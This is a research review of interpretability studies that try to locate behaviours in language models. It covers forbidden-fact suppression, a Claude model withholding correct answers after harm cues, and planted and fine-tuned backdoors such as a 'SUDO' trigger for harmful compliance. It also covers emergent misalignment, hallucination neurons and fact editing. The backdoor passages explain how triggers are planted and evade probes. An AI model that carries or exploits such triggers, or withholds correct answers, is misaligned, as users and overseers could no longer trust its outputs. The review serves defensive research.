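In an earlier study, *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a simple rule spread over many parts of Llama 2 chat models. They told the models to complete a fact truthfully but never to use a certain word. Given "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the model should say "California" if the forbidden word is "Florida", but not if it is "California". On average, the odds of the model giving the right answer were more than a thousand times lower when that answer was forbidden than when a wrong one was.

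"Forbidden Facts" divided the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model into 1,057 components: 1,024 attention heads, 32 MLP blocks and the initial token vector. It copied each component's output from a run where the right answer was forbidden into a run where a wrong answer was forbidden, and ranked the components by how much this lowered the odds of the right answer. Copying the outputs of the top 35 components together (28 heads and 7 MLP blocks) suppressed the right answer as strongly as copying all 1,057. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, this took 36 and 34 components respectively.

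No single component accounts for most of the effect. The strongest attention head lowers the odds of the forbidden word by a factor of about 2.3, which is only 12% of the total effect on a logarithmic scale. The heads also differ in where they attend. The strongest gives 57% of its attention to the forbidden word, while another of the top heads gives it only 0.04%. After what they call a moderate amount of effort, Wang and colleagues could not fully explain what determines where even one of these heads attends.

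More than 35 components may contribute to the suppression, because some components work against it and the 35 only have to match the net total. The method also measures only direct effects on the output. It would miss the contribution of a head that detects the forbidden word and passes the information to later heads, so the 35 are mainly the components that produce the suppression. Each MLP block counts as one component although it contains thousands of neurons, so the number can't be compared with Arora and colleagues' 200.

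As with the bracket circuit, knowing the components helped to predict a mistake. One of the suppressing heads tended to attend to "California" even when the word was allowed. Wang and colleagues therefore forbade the irrelevant word "floor" and described the model in its instructions as an assistant "from California". The probability of the right answer fell from 96.3% to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Restoring only the strongest head's normal output made "California" the top answer again, at 37.3%. The model follows the rule partly through rough heuristics that can suppress an allowed word.

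### Withholding an answer

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which the behaviour depends much more on a single latent. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance level.

The model still seemed to represent which option was right. A latent for correct answers was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. But the heads that normally select the right option attended to it less, because latents that detect harm interacted in these heads with a latent for refusing and offering an alternative.

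Suppressing that one refusal latent brought accuracy back to 93%, so the latent has a strong effect on the behaviour. Suppressing it only where some middle-layer heads compute their queries worked equally well, which is good evidence that it acts through attention.

The detector was harder to locate. Suppressing the harm latent on the right option did not reliably restore the right answer. Strengthening it on the *wrong* option raised accuracy to 81%, but only with steering in more and earlier layers. The model may combine signs of harm from many layers before a single latent turns them into a refusal. But the researchers may also have needed to suppress several harm latents at once, and their dictionary captures only part of the signal. The base model gets all 129 questions right despite the harmful statements, so the model started withholding right answers only in later training, though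 parts of the circuit may be older.

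## Where does a planted trigger act inside a model?

The parts of Claude that detect harm are hard to find, partly because nobody can say exactly which inputs count as harmful. A planted trigger avoids this difficulty because researchers know exactly which tokens make it up and where in the text it is first complete. They can also make negative examples that differ from the trigger in only one respect, such as a fake Latin phrase of the same length or the real tokens in another order.

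A backdoor is a trigger together with the behaviour it sets off. An attacker could plant one by slipping examples into a model's training data, so much of this research comes from computer security. Kulumba and colleagues prefer to study mechanisms with a harmless backdoor, because harmful ones can also change how a model behaves without the trigger. Comparing runs with and without the trigger would then miss part of the training's effect.

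A fixed phrase gives researchers this control, but it is an unusual condition. A model may detect nine Latin tokens quite differently from how it detects that a name is unfamiliar.

### The search for one compromised neuron

The idea that a backdoor acts through a single neuron comes from research on image classifiers. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that give a fixed answer, such as "airplane", to almost any image with a certain pattern stamped on it. They looked for neurons they called compromised by changing one neuron's activation at a time and recording the score of every label. A neuron was suspect if some activation raised the same label's score on all images. Neurons for real features, such as wings, can do this too, so they also tried to construct a pattern that activated the suspect neuron and changed the answer on every image. They tested 177 classifiers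 with backdoors and 144 without, and the method detected over 90% of the backdoors in most settings.

The method assumes that stimulating one neuron is enough, and Liu and colleagues warned that more advanced attacks might break this assumption. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes one, a backdoor that responds only when an image contains both a yellow triangle and a red square. It easily evaded the scan. A search for single sufficient neurons would likewise miss both detectors in the toy network with an AND.

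Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, studied whole attention and MLP blocks instead of neurons. They trained GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, to write toxic text after a three-word phrase. When prompts contained the phrase, a classifier gave the model's answers an average toxicity probability of 0.29. Mean-ablating the second MLP lowered this to 0.16, the third to 0.13, and both together to 0.12. These early MLPs therefore contribute to the behaviour, but ablating them did not remove it completely. In a three-layer toy model, however, ablating any one MLP stopped the behaviour completely.

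Lamparth and Reuel also trained the model with some of its weights frozen. Freezing the MLP in layer 22 reduced the toxicity to 0.12, a slightly larger reduction than from freezing the MLP in layer 2, although ablating such late layers in the finished model had little effect. So an MLP can help a model learn a backdoor without being important for it afterwards. They caution that their evidence doesn't show that any of these parts is necessary and sufficient.

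### Assembling the Latin phrase

Kulumba and colleagues traced the trigger's signal from input to output in Gaperon-8B, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 31. They patched activations from runs with the Latin phrase into runs where noise had replaced the phrase.

Restoring the residual stream at all nine trigger positions brought back almost the whole preference for French, even at layer 0. Restoring only the last position brought back little in the earliest layers, but recovery rose steeply around layers 4 and 5 and levelled off after about layer 7. The model therefore has to move information from the other trigger tokens to the last one, and it does most of this in layers 3 to 7.

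Attention heads move information between token positions, so the researchers patched the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time. The strongest head restored about 3% of the preference for French, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. When the trigger's tokens were in random order, every head's effect was close to zero.

So no single head detects the phrase. But 3% may understate how much the strongest head matters. If the model needs several pieces of the phrase at once, restoring one piece has little effect, as with detector A in the AND network. The result could come from many weak heads whose effects add up, or from a few heads that work only together.

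The exact layers depend partly on how the researchers removed the trigger. When they used noise, the model wrote repeated characters, code fragments or other nonsense in six of ten cases they inspected, so they repeated some tests with common English words instead. The two methods agreed to within about three percentage points from layer 7 onwards, but at layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 1% with noise and 47% with English words.

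Kulumba and colleagues explain that noise leaves the attention heads in later layers with meaningless input. Even so, the 47% suggests that about half of the signal is already present by layer 3. In another test, they blocked attention to the trigger tokens, and layers 0 and 17 appeared critical. The model may therefore begin assembling the signal earlier than the range of layers 3 to 7 suggests.

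### Three words in almost any order

The trigger consists of three words, A, B and C, of three tokens each. The model's training data always had them in the same order, but most other orders work almost as well:

| Order of the words | Switches to French |
|---|---|
| A B C (planted) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

Shuffling all nine tokens, which also breaks up the words, usually prevents the switch. The switch evidently depends on the words being intact but hardly on their order. Phrases that only reorder the words would therefore be useless as negative examples in a search for the trigger's detector, since nearly all of them set off the behaviour.

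Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the early heads first build up each word, then add the three results to the stream at the last position. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, which explains five of the six rows. But if that were the whole explanation, C B A should work too. The researchers suspect that the reversed order puts the words in positions that later heads aren't set up to read.

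The position of one word can't be the whole explanation, because C also comes first in C A B, B also comes second in A B C, and A also comes last in B C A. Perhaps having C first and having A last each weaken the signal slightly, and it falls below the level needed to produce French only when both occur. The measured rates fit this idea, though nobody has tested it.

### A signal that language probes miss

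After the phrase has been assembled, the signal stays at the last position, but it doesn't look like French. The researchers trained a probe at each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences, and the probes detected ordinary French text at every layer. For prompts with the trigger, they gave almost no probability to French between layers 17 and 26, even though the switch depends on the last position in those layers. In the last layer, the probability was nearly 1.

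The paper's abstract describes the signal as "orthogonal" (perpendicular) to the direction for natural language, but the researchers' own check weakens this description. They found that the French-minus-English differences from the 30 pairs agree well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29 the differences vary so much in direction that their average isn't a stable axis, so there is no definite direction for the signal to be perpendicular to. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the patching results.

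The probe results also have a more ordinary explanation. Each training sentence was in one language throughout, so the probes had no examples from which to learn the difference between the language of the text so far and the language of the next word. At the end of the trigger, the text so far is English with three Latin words. A probe that outputs "English" there may be classifying that text correctly while carrying no information about what the model will write next. Under either explanation, anyone who monitors the middle layers for French will miss this backdoor.

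In the middle of the network, only the combined output of the attention heads in layer 17 had a clearly positive effect. Restoring it recovered 22% of the preference for French on average, but with a standard deviation of 15 points between prompts. Zeroing that output, or removing the layer's heads one by one, did not reduce the switch to French much. The researchers do not settle what role it plays.

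Heads in layer 17 might read the trigger tokens a second time, which would weaken their claim that the whole circuit runs through one position. Corrupting the other eight trigger positions had no effect, but they tested this only from layer 28 onwards. The last position is necessary throughout, but that doesn't rule out a second reading in layer 17.

### The last MLP

Restoring the output of the MLP in layer 31 had the largest single effect. It recovered about 62% of the preference for French, nearly three times as much as layer 17, and the result was almost the same with English words in place of noise. This MLP turns the signal into higher scores for French words.

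The restored output already includes the work of earlier layers, as with the "Nobel Peace" neuron, so this result doesn't mean that 62% of the backdoor is located in the MLP. The MLP is a strong driver, but the experiment gives no reason to call it a detector. The researchers also patched the whole block at once, which doesn't show whether a handful of its neurons or thousands of them do the conversion.

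### Trigger heads and language heads

Lasnier and colleagues asked whether a trigger acts through components of its own or through those the model already uses to choose a language. They studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, which contain a second Latin trigger that switches the output to German. As negative examples, they made ten fake triggers for each language, matching the real trigger's token count word by word.

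To find trigger heads, they took a head's average output over prompts with the real trigger and copied it into a run with a fake one. They then measured how much the probability of the correct French or German next word rose. To find language heads, they did the same without any trigger, copying from prompts in French or German into prompts in English. They kept the ten strongest heads from each search and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads on the two lists. If $x$ heads are on both lists, then

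$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{x}{20 - x}$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models and two languages, so the two sets of ten heads had three to six in common. Two random sets of ten from the roughly 1,000 heads in the 8B model would share 0.1 heads on average. Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, depend on many of the same language heads, so these heads aren't a by-product of the triggers.

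The overlap is weaker evidence than the comparison with random heads suggests. Both searches score a head by how much it raises the probability of the same French or German word, so both favour heads that help produce that word, whatever caused the model to choose that language. Comparing the trigger heads with the heads for an unrelated behaviour would be a stricter test.

The outputs of the shared heads are better evidence. For the head with the most overlap in each model, Lasnier and colleagues compared its average output after a trigger with its average output in ordinary text of the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, apart from French in the smallest model (0.13). The similarity between French and German outputs was much closer to zero. The head therefore produces similar output whether a trigger or the preceding text determines the language.

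Removing the shared heads made the models clearly worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models have other ways to produce French because their training data contained so much of it. Each shared head would then be able to promote French, but none would be necessary.

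The measure may also understate the effect because it covers the whole continuation, and after the first few words, the French already written can be enough to keep the model's output in French. That can't be the full explanation, since the same measure did show an effect for German.

### Where the two studies agree and disagree

Both studies find that the trigger forms early, at its last token. Lasnier and colleagues place this within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the 8B model's depth, or around layers 2 to 4. That is somewhat earlier than the other study's range of layers 3 to 7, but it fits the 47% recovery at layer 3 with English words. Lasnier and colleagues used fake triggers instead of noise, so the later range may partly reflect damage from the noise. The 24B model is deeper, but the trigger still forms in its first four to seven layers.

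Both studies also point to layer 17. One head there was among the strongest for both the French and the German trigger, and Kulumba and colleagues found their unexplained 22% in that layer's attention output. The overlap makes the 22% less likely to be a fluke, but it doesn't explain what the layer does.

Their main conclusions seem to conflict, but both can be true at different depths of the model. One paper concludes that the trigger co-opts the model's language components, and the other that its signal bypasses the model's representation of language. The shared heads that stand out in the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30, just above the layers where the probes detect no French. The signal could pass through the middle layers in a separate form and engage the model's usual components for French only near the end.

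The papers are harder to reconcile on which late components matter most. Lasnier and colleagues searched among attention heads and found a few important ones near the output. Kulumba and colleagues patched the attention and MLP outputs of whole layers, and the last MLP had by far the largest effect. Their search for individual heads covered only layers 3 to 6, so they never tested the late heads separately. If the last MLP can use the signal without the late heads, that would also explain why removing those heads hardly affects French.

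These results may not apply to other backdoors, because both papers study one family of models and one kind of behaviour. Kulumba and colleagues also got only noisy results with the German trigger, and they attribute this to the model's poor German.

### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

Gaperon learned its triggers during its original training on a huge amount of text. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, instead added backdoors to finished chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, by fine-tuning them on 1,000 examples, about a tenth of which were poisoned. They planted three kinds:

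- A trigger sentence makes the model label world news as sports.
- The phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start of a request makes it refuse.
- The word "SUDO" anywhere in a harmful request makes it comply.

Simple classifiers distinguished prompts with a trigger from prompts without one with 90% to 100% accuracy from layer 1 onwards. This doesn't conflict with the failure of language probes in Gaperon, because the classifiers were trained on examples of the trigger itself, while the language probes tested for its effect.

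To find the responsible heads, Yu and colleagues recorded each head's average output on prompts with the trigger. They inserted these averages into clean runs, one head at a time, and ranked the heads by how much more likely the backdoor's answer became. Then they zeroed the highest-ranked heads on prompts with the trigger and measured how often the backdoor still worked:

| Model | Backdoor | No heads removed | 1 head | 16 heads | 32 heads |
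|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wrong label | 100% | 98.4% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2 | Refusal | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2 | Harmful compliance | 75.8% | 60.9% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 | Wrong label | 91.9% | 90.3% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 | Refusal | 100% | 100% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 | Harmful compliance | 78.9% | 75.0% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

Removing the 32 heads in the last column, about 3% of the total, cuts the success rate by over 90% in two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. The figure in the abstract applies only to these two. In the other four, the cut ranges from 9% to 67%. The backdoors therefore differ in how much they depend on a small set of heads, even within one model.

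The refusal backdoor in Llama-2 also shows that a component can promote a behaviour without being necessary for it. Inserting the output of one attention head in layer 30 into clean runs raised the probability of each token of the refusal by about 20 percentage points. But removing the top-ranked head, or even the top four heads, left the backdoor working every time.

Yu and colleagues then added up the average outputs of the 32 heads and called the sum a backdoor vector. They added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of clean prompts, choosing the layer where it worked best. The success rate rose from 0% to between 27% and 100%, depending on the model and backdoor. With vectors made from random heads, it never rose above 7%. Subtracting the backdoor vector from prompts with the trigger brought the success rate below 5% in four of the six cases.

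One direction can thus switch these backdoors on or off fairly well. This doesn't show that they have a single location, because the vector combines the outputs of heads from many layers and inserts them all at once. Inserting it after layer 27 had almost no effect, so it seems to work only if later layers process it.

### When a backdoor only seems to be gone

These figures depend on what counts as success. For the refusal backdoor, only one exact wording counts. If the model outputs "We are sorry" instead of the "I am sorry" it was trained to output, the attempt counts as a failure, even though the user still gets no answer.

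In a later replication with the same two models and the refusal trigger, removing 32 heads from Llama-2 reduced the success rate to about 65%, similar to the original result. But when another language model judged the answers by their content, it found almost no improvement, with about 99% of the requests still failing to get a good answer. Most of the answers that no longer contained the exact wording were refusals in other words.

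A stricter measure asks how many good answers come back. If $G_{\text{after}}$ is the share of good answers to prompts with the trigger after the intervention, and $G_{\text{normal}}$ is the share the model would give without a trigger, then

$$\text{remaining effect} = 1 - \frac{G_{\text{after}}}{G_{\text{normal}}}$$

After the backdoor vector was subtracted from Llama-2, 30.5% of answers were good, compared with 65.6% normally. About 54% of the effect remained (1 − 30.5/65.6), so the intervention removed about 46% of the backdoor, not the 95% that the exact wording suggested. In Qwen, the figure fell from 75% to 28%.

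The choice of measure also changes where the backdoor seems to act. In Llama-2, subtracting the vector at layer 20 was best at removing the exact wording of the apology, but about 70% of the answers were still the same apology, slightly shortened. Subtracting it at layer 11 produced the most good answers, ten times as many as at layer 20. A researcher who relied on the success rate, which is based on exact wording, would have looked for the mechanism in the wrong part of the model.

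Removing heads also made both models refuse harmless requests that contained no trigger, and these refusals had begun by the time the backdoor started to weaken. At least some of the removed heads therefore have other functions, so the effect of removing them is poor evidence that they belong specifically to the backdoor.

The replication covers only the refusal backdoor, where removing heads had worked worst. The results for wrong labels and harmful compliance may replicate better. But a low backdoor success rate could also hide problems in those results, such as the model choosing another wrong label or writing nonsense instead of harmful advice.

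### Triggers that nobody planted

A model can also acquire a trigger by accident. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make a model give harmful or deceptive answers on many other topics, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Developers try to prevent this by mixing in good examples, by training on good examples afterwards, or by giving an acceptable reason for the bad ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that each of these remedies can leave a model that still behaves badly when a cue from the training data is present.

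| Training data | Cue in the prompt | Bad answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, of which 20% are fish dishes with poisonous ingredients (GPT-4o) | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat (GPT-4o) | An instruction to format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats (GPT-4o) | The same instruction | Close to 0% | 0.4% |
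| Insecure code that users request for teaching (GPT-4.1) | A remark that the answer is for a class | Close to 0% | 7.1% |

The fish recipes show how such a trigger arises. All the recipes with fish were poisonous and the rest were safe, so the model could use the word "fish" to determine which kind of answer to give. It then applied this rule far outside cooking, for example to a question about making money in the maritime industry.

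Unlike the Latin phrase, these triggers have no clear boundary. Dubiński and colleagues used training data that normally makes a model claim to be Hitler when a prompt has a special format. They added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to all the training examples, hoping the model would connect the claim with it. In nine of ten training runs, the claim became rare or disappeared when the instruction was absent. With the instruction, its rate was close to 100%. But the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the claim back too. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought it back in 90% of answers from some runs and in none from others, although the training examples were the same.

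Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning both shifts a model's general tendencies and teaches it separate tendencies tied to features of the context. If so, the remedies would mostly undo the general shift. As indirect support, they cite the overlapping heads in Gaperon and work by Soligo and colleagues, who found different directions for broad and narrow misalignment.

The evidence for these triggers concerns only what the models write, so it doesn't identify a component that detects fish or one that makes the answer harmful. The trigger may work like the circuit behind the extra rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where an always-active signal from training combines with a detector for the topic. Or the cue may activate a direction for misalignment that is otherwise inactive. Recording activations without the cue would help distinguish these explanations, because a misalignment signal should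 appear on ordinary prompts only if the first is correct. Outside researchers can't make such recordings in GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. But training on the mixture of insecure code and helpful chat also produced a hidden trigger in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public, so researchers could run this test there and patch activations between prompts with and without the Python instruction.

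## Does a successful intervention show that the behaviour sits only there?

Uniqueness is the hardest of the five claims to support, because it also covers every component the researcher left alone. An intervention on one neuron can change the output completely without giving any information about the others. In the toy network with an OR, detectors A and B each pass the test of sufficiency. To support uniqueness, a researcher has to look for alternatives like B and fail to find them.

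### Neurons that predict false answers

A hallucination is a plausible but false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than one in 1,000 neurons are enough to predict when a model will give one. (This is a different Gao from the one who studied weight-sparse transformers.) They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For each neuron $j$, they measured how large its contribution $h_t^{(j)}$ was compared with the whole output $h_t$ of its feed-forward block at token $t$:

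$$\text{contribution}_{j,t} = \frac{\|h_t^{(j)}\|}{\|h_t\|}$$

They averaged this ratio over the tokens of the answer, leaving out filler such as "The answer is". Then they trained a sparse probe to recognise false answers. They used an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights) to push most weights to exactly zero, rather than fixing the number of neurons in advance. They called the neurons that kept a positive weight H-neurons.

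In Gemma-3-4B, this left about 35 of 348,160 neurons. A probe on them classified 76.9% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 62.0% for a probe on equally many random neurons. On biomedical questions, the figures were 71.0% and 56.0%. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the probe on H-neurons did worse than the one on random neurons for questions about things that don't exist.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, give in to wrong corrections and follow harmful instructions. They treat hallucination as one form of excessive compliance, so even on their account the neurons aren't specific to hallucination.

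### Why a sparse probe picks arbitrary neurons

Suppose two neurons have identical activations, and the probe works best when their weights add up to 2. Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) make the same predictions, and the L1 penalty is 2 in each case. If the second neuron's activations are 1% larger in the training sample, the solution with the smallest penalty gives it all the weight and drops the first. With another sample, the first neuron could get all the weight instead. An L2 penalty, which sums the squares of the weights, would be 4, 2 and 4 for the three options, so it favours splitting the weight between the neurons.

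An L1 probe can therefore predict hallucinations well from a short list of neurons while ignoring others that carry the same information. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues tested whether this had happened. They repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma 4B, using questions from TriviaQA (trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches), and then applied five checks. Where the table gives three results, they are for these datasets in the order listed. Overlap is the Jaccard index.

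| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Find each selected neuron's closest match outside the set | Over about 30% have a match with a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 do |
| Repeat the selection on five random resamples of the data | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69, 0.45 |
| Select neurons with an L2 penalty instead | Fewer than half are the same | 10%, 25%, 0% |
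| Intervene on random neurons from the same layers | A similar effect | 48.2% accuracy, against 47.2% for H-neurons |
| Compare the neurons selected on different datasets and models | Overlap near zero | No neuron in all three sets |

Detection held up well with four to nine neurons per dataset. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and these neurons reached 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. But the choice of neurons was unstable. An overlap of 0.47 between two sets of ten means that they share about six neurons. That is still far more than chance would produce among 348,160 neurons, so the selection does pick up a real signal.

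The neurons selected on BioASQ and those selected on NQ-Open do not overlap. Yet the probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.81 when Cavus and colleagues applied it to BioASQ. At least two separate sets of neurons therefore carry information about false biomedical answers.

The causal effect was small. Setting nine H-neurons to zero lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, a drop of 2.4 percentage points. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop might have occurred with any neurons in those layers. Cavus and colleagues describe the effect as significant beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares silencing the H-neurons with doing nothing, not with silencing random neurons. In MedGemma on BioASQ, silencing the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while silencing random neurons raised it by 1.8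 points.

It is also odd that accuracy fell. If these neurons cause false answers, silencing them should make the model more accurate. One possible reason is that the scoring rule counts a refusal as wrong, so the model would get no credit for declining to answer instead of inventing something. General damage to the model could also explain a drop of this size, and the study didn't check for it by testing other abilities.

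The five checks make it very doubtful that the H-neurons are the only detectors. They are weaker evidence on whether other neurons are equally good drivers, because nobody silenced the close matches outside the set. Cavus and colleagues propose doing this in future work, and also silencing single neurons. One candidate for single silencing is a neuron in layer 16 that the search selected in Gemma on both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and in MedGemma on BioASQ.

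An earlier re-test, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026), covered five models and six domains, including law, finance and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.78 when the training and test questions came from the same domain, but only 0.56 when they came from different ones. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, even a misjudged moral question or a missed bug, which may have little in common with inventing a fact. Probes transferred better between the three question-answering datasets in the later study, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.87.

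Vaddi and Vaddi also repeated each selection with different random seeds and found an average overlap of 0.47, which they took as confirmation that the neurons reflect a real signal. The later study treats the same level of overlap as a warning. Both readings are reasonable, because an overlap of 0.47 is good evidence that there is some signal but weak evidence that it is located in a particular list of neurons.

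### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Facts allow a more direct test of the link between location and intervention. Researchers can estimate where a model holds a fact, then try to edit it in many layers and see whether the edits work best at the estimated location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) did this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers.

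To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". Then they restored the clean MLP outputs of five adjacent layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned. To edit a fact, they used a method called ROME, which changes the matrix of write vectors in one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If $p$ is the probability of that answer before the edit and $p'$ the probability after it, the success of the edit is

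$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.91 scores 0.9.

At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model, edit success fell slightly as the tracing effect rose, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If edits worked best where the fact is stored, the correlation would be positive. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

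However, ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation to explain. The other experiments are more informative. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. That largest gain came from a rather artificial task, in which the edited model had to recall the fact from the same noisy input that tracing uses.

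They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others have added. On this view, causal tracing can still be correct, because it estimates where information about the fact is in an ordinary run, while an edit tests where a researcher can insert a different answer.

Later work has partly restored the link between localisation and editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that causal tracing mainly finds components that extract the answer and neglects those that look up the fact, and that editing the lookup components gives more robust results. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that locating facts in individual neurons leads to better edits than causal tracing, especially in leaving unrelated facts unchanged. Localisation methods other than causal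 tracing may well help with editing, but a better edit still doesn't show that the old fact was stored only in the edited components.

Results for causal tracing itself are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33. The LLaDA result is compatible with the GPT-J result because it compares whole layers. Tracing can identify a generally good region for edits without predicting which layer is best for a particular fact.

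The location can even depend on the prompt's wording. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third phrasing. Three prompts are only an illustration, but a claim about one layer would have to hold across such rephrasings.

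### Random attention heads work too

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, compared the alternatives more fairly. They started from inference-time intervention, which shifts the activations of the attention heads that a probe ranks highest. In Alpaca-7B, shifting the top 16 of 1,024 heads made answers more truthful, while shifting 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this is good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

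But the usual method pushes each head along the difference between its average outputs on true and false answers. A head whose outputs differ little gets a noisy direction, so the comparison favours the heads that the probe selected. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads then worked about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model, and editing random heads often worked just as well.

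Sixteen heads might be enough to produce any behaviour. Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment with 24 random heads, one at a time, and five of them matched the fine-tuned model, though none of the five was good at predicting truthfulness.

These edits are only partly local. Each one writes to the residual stream through the chosen head alone, but its strength at every token depends on the outputs of all the heads in that layer. The chosen head may therefore carry information that it didn't have before the edit. This makes it unlikely that each of the five heads "contains" truthfulness, and it supports the paper's main conclusion that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a behaviour was located beforehand.

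### Waking a dormant path

Liu and Chen's planted pathways showed that an intervention can succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen without any planting, when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. To patch a direction $v$ of length one, they change the activation $h_B$ of the current run so that its value along $v$ matches that of another run, $h_A$:

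$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

A block with two neurons is enough to show the problem. Suppose that a trigger makes the model switch to French, but its signal bypasses this block through the residual stream, and the block plays no part in the switch. The first neuron's activation is 1 with the trigger and −1 without it, but later layers don't use it. The second neuron's activation, $h_2$, is always 0, although changing it would affect later layers. The signal in the stream, $s$, is 4 with the trigger and −2 without it. The French logit minus the English logit is $s + 6h_2$.

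Suppose an English run has activations (−1, 0), a French run has activations (1, 0), and we patch the French run's value along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$ into the English run. The value along $v$ is −0.71 in the English run and 0.71 in the French run, so the patch adds $1.41v$, or (1, 1), to the English activations.

| What is patched | Activations afterwards | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
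| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −2 |
| The first neuron | (1, 0) | −2 |
| The second neuron | (−1, 0) | −2 |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | −2 |
| The diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 4 |

Patching the diagonal direction restores the full preference for French, while patching the whole block has no effect. The first neuron's activation differs between the runs but doesn't affect the output. The second neuron does affect the output, but its activation is the same in both runs. Patching along the diagonal uses the difference in the first neuron to shift the second to an activation that never occurs in ordinary runs.

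In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on what it writes. This leaves plenty of room for misleading directions. Makelov and colleagues expect them in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components, and found some even after replacing an MLP's weights with random numbers.

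Their main experiment used sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". The model does this partly by using a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. They used gradient descent to find a direction for this signal in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP made the preference slightly stronger.

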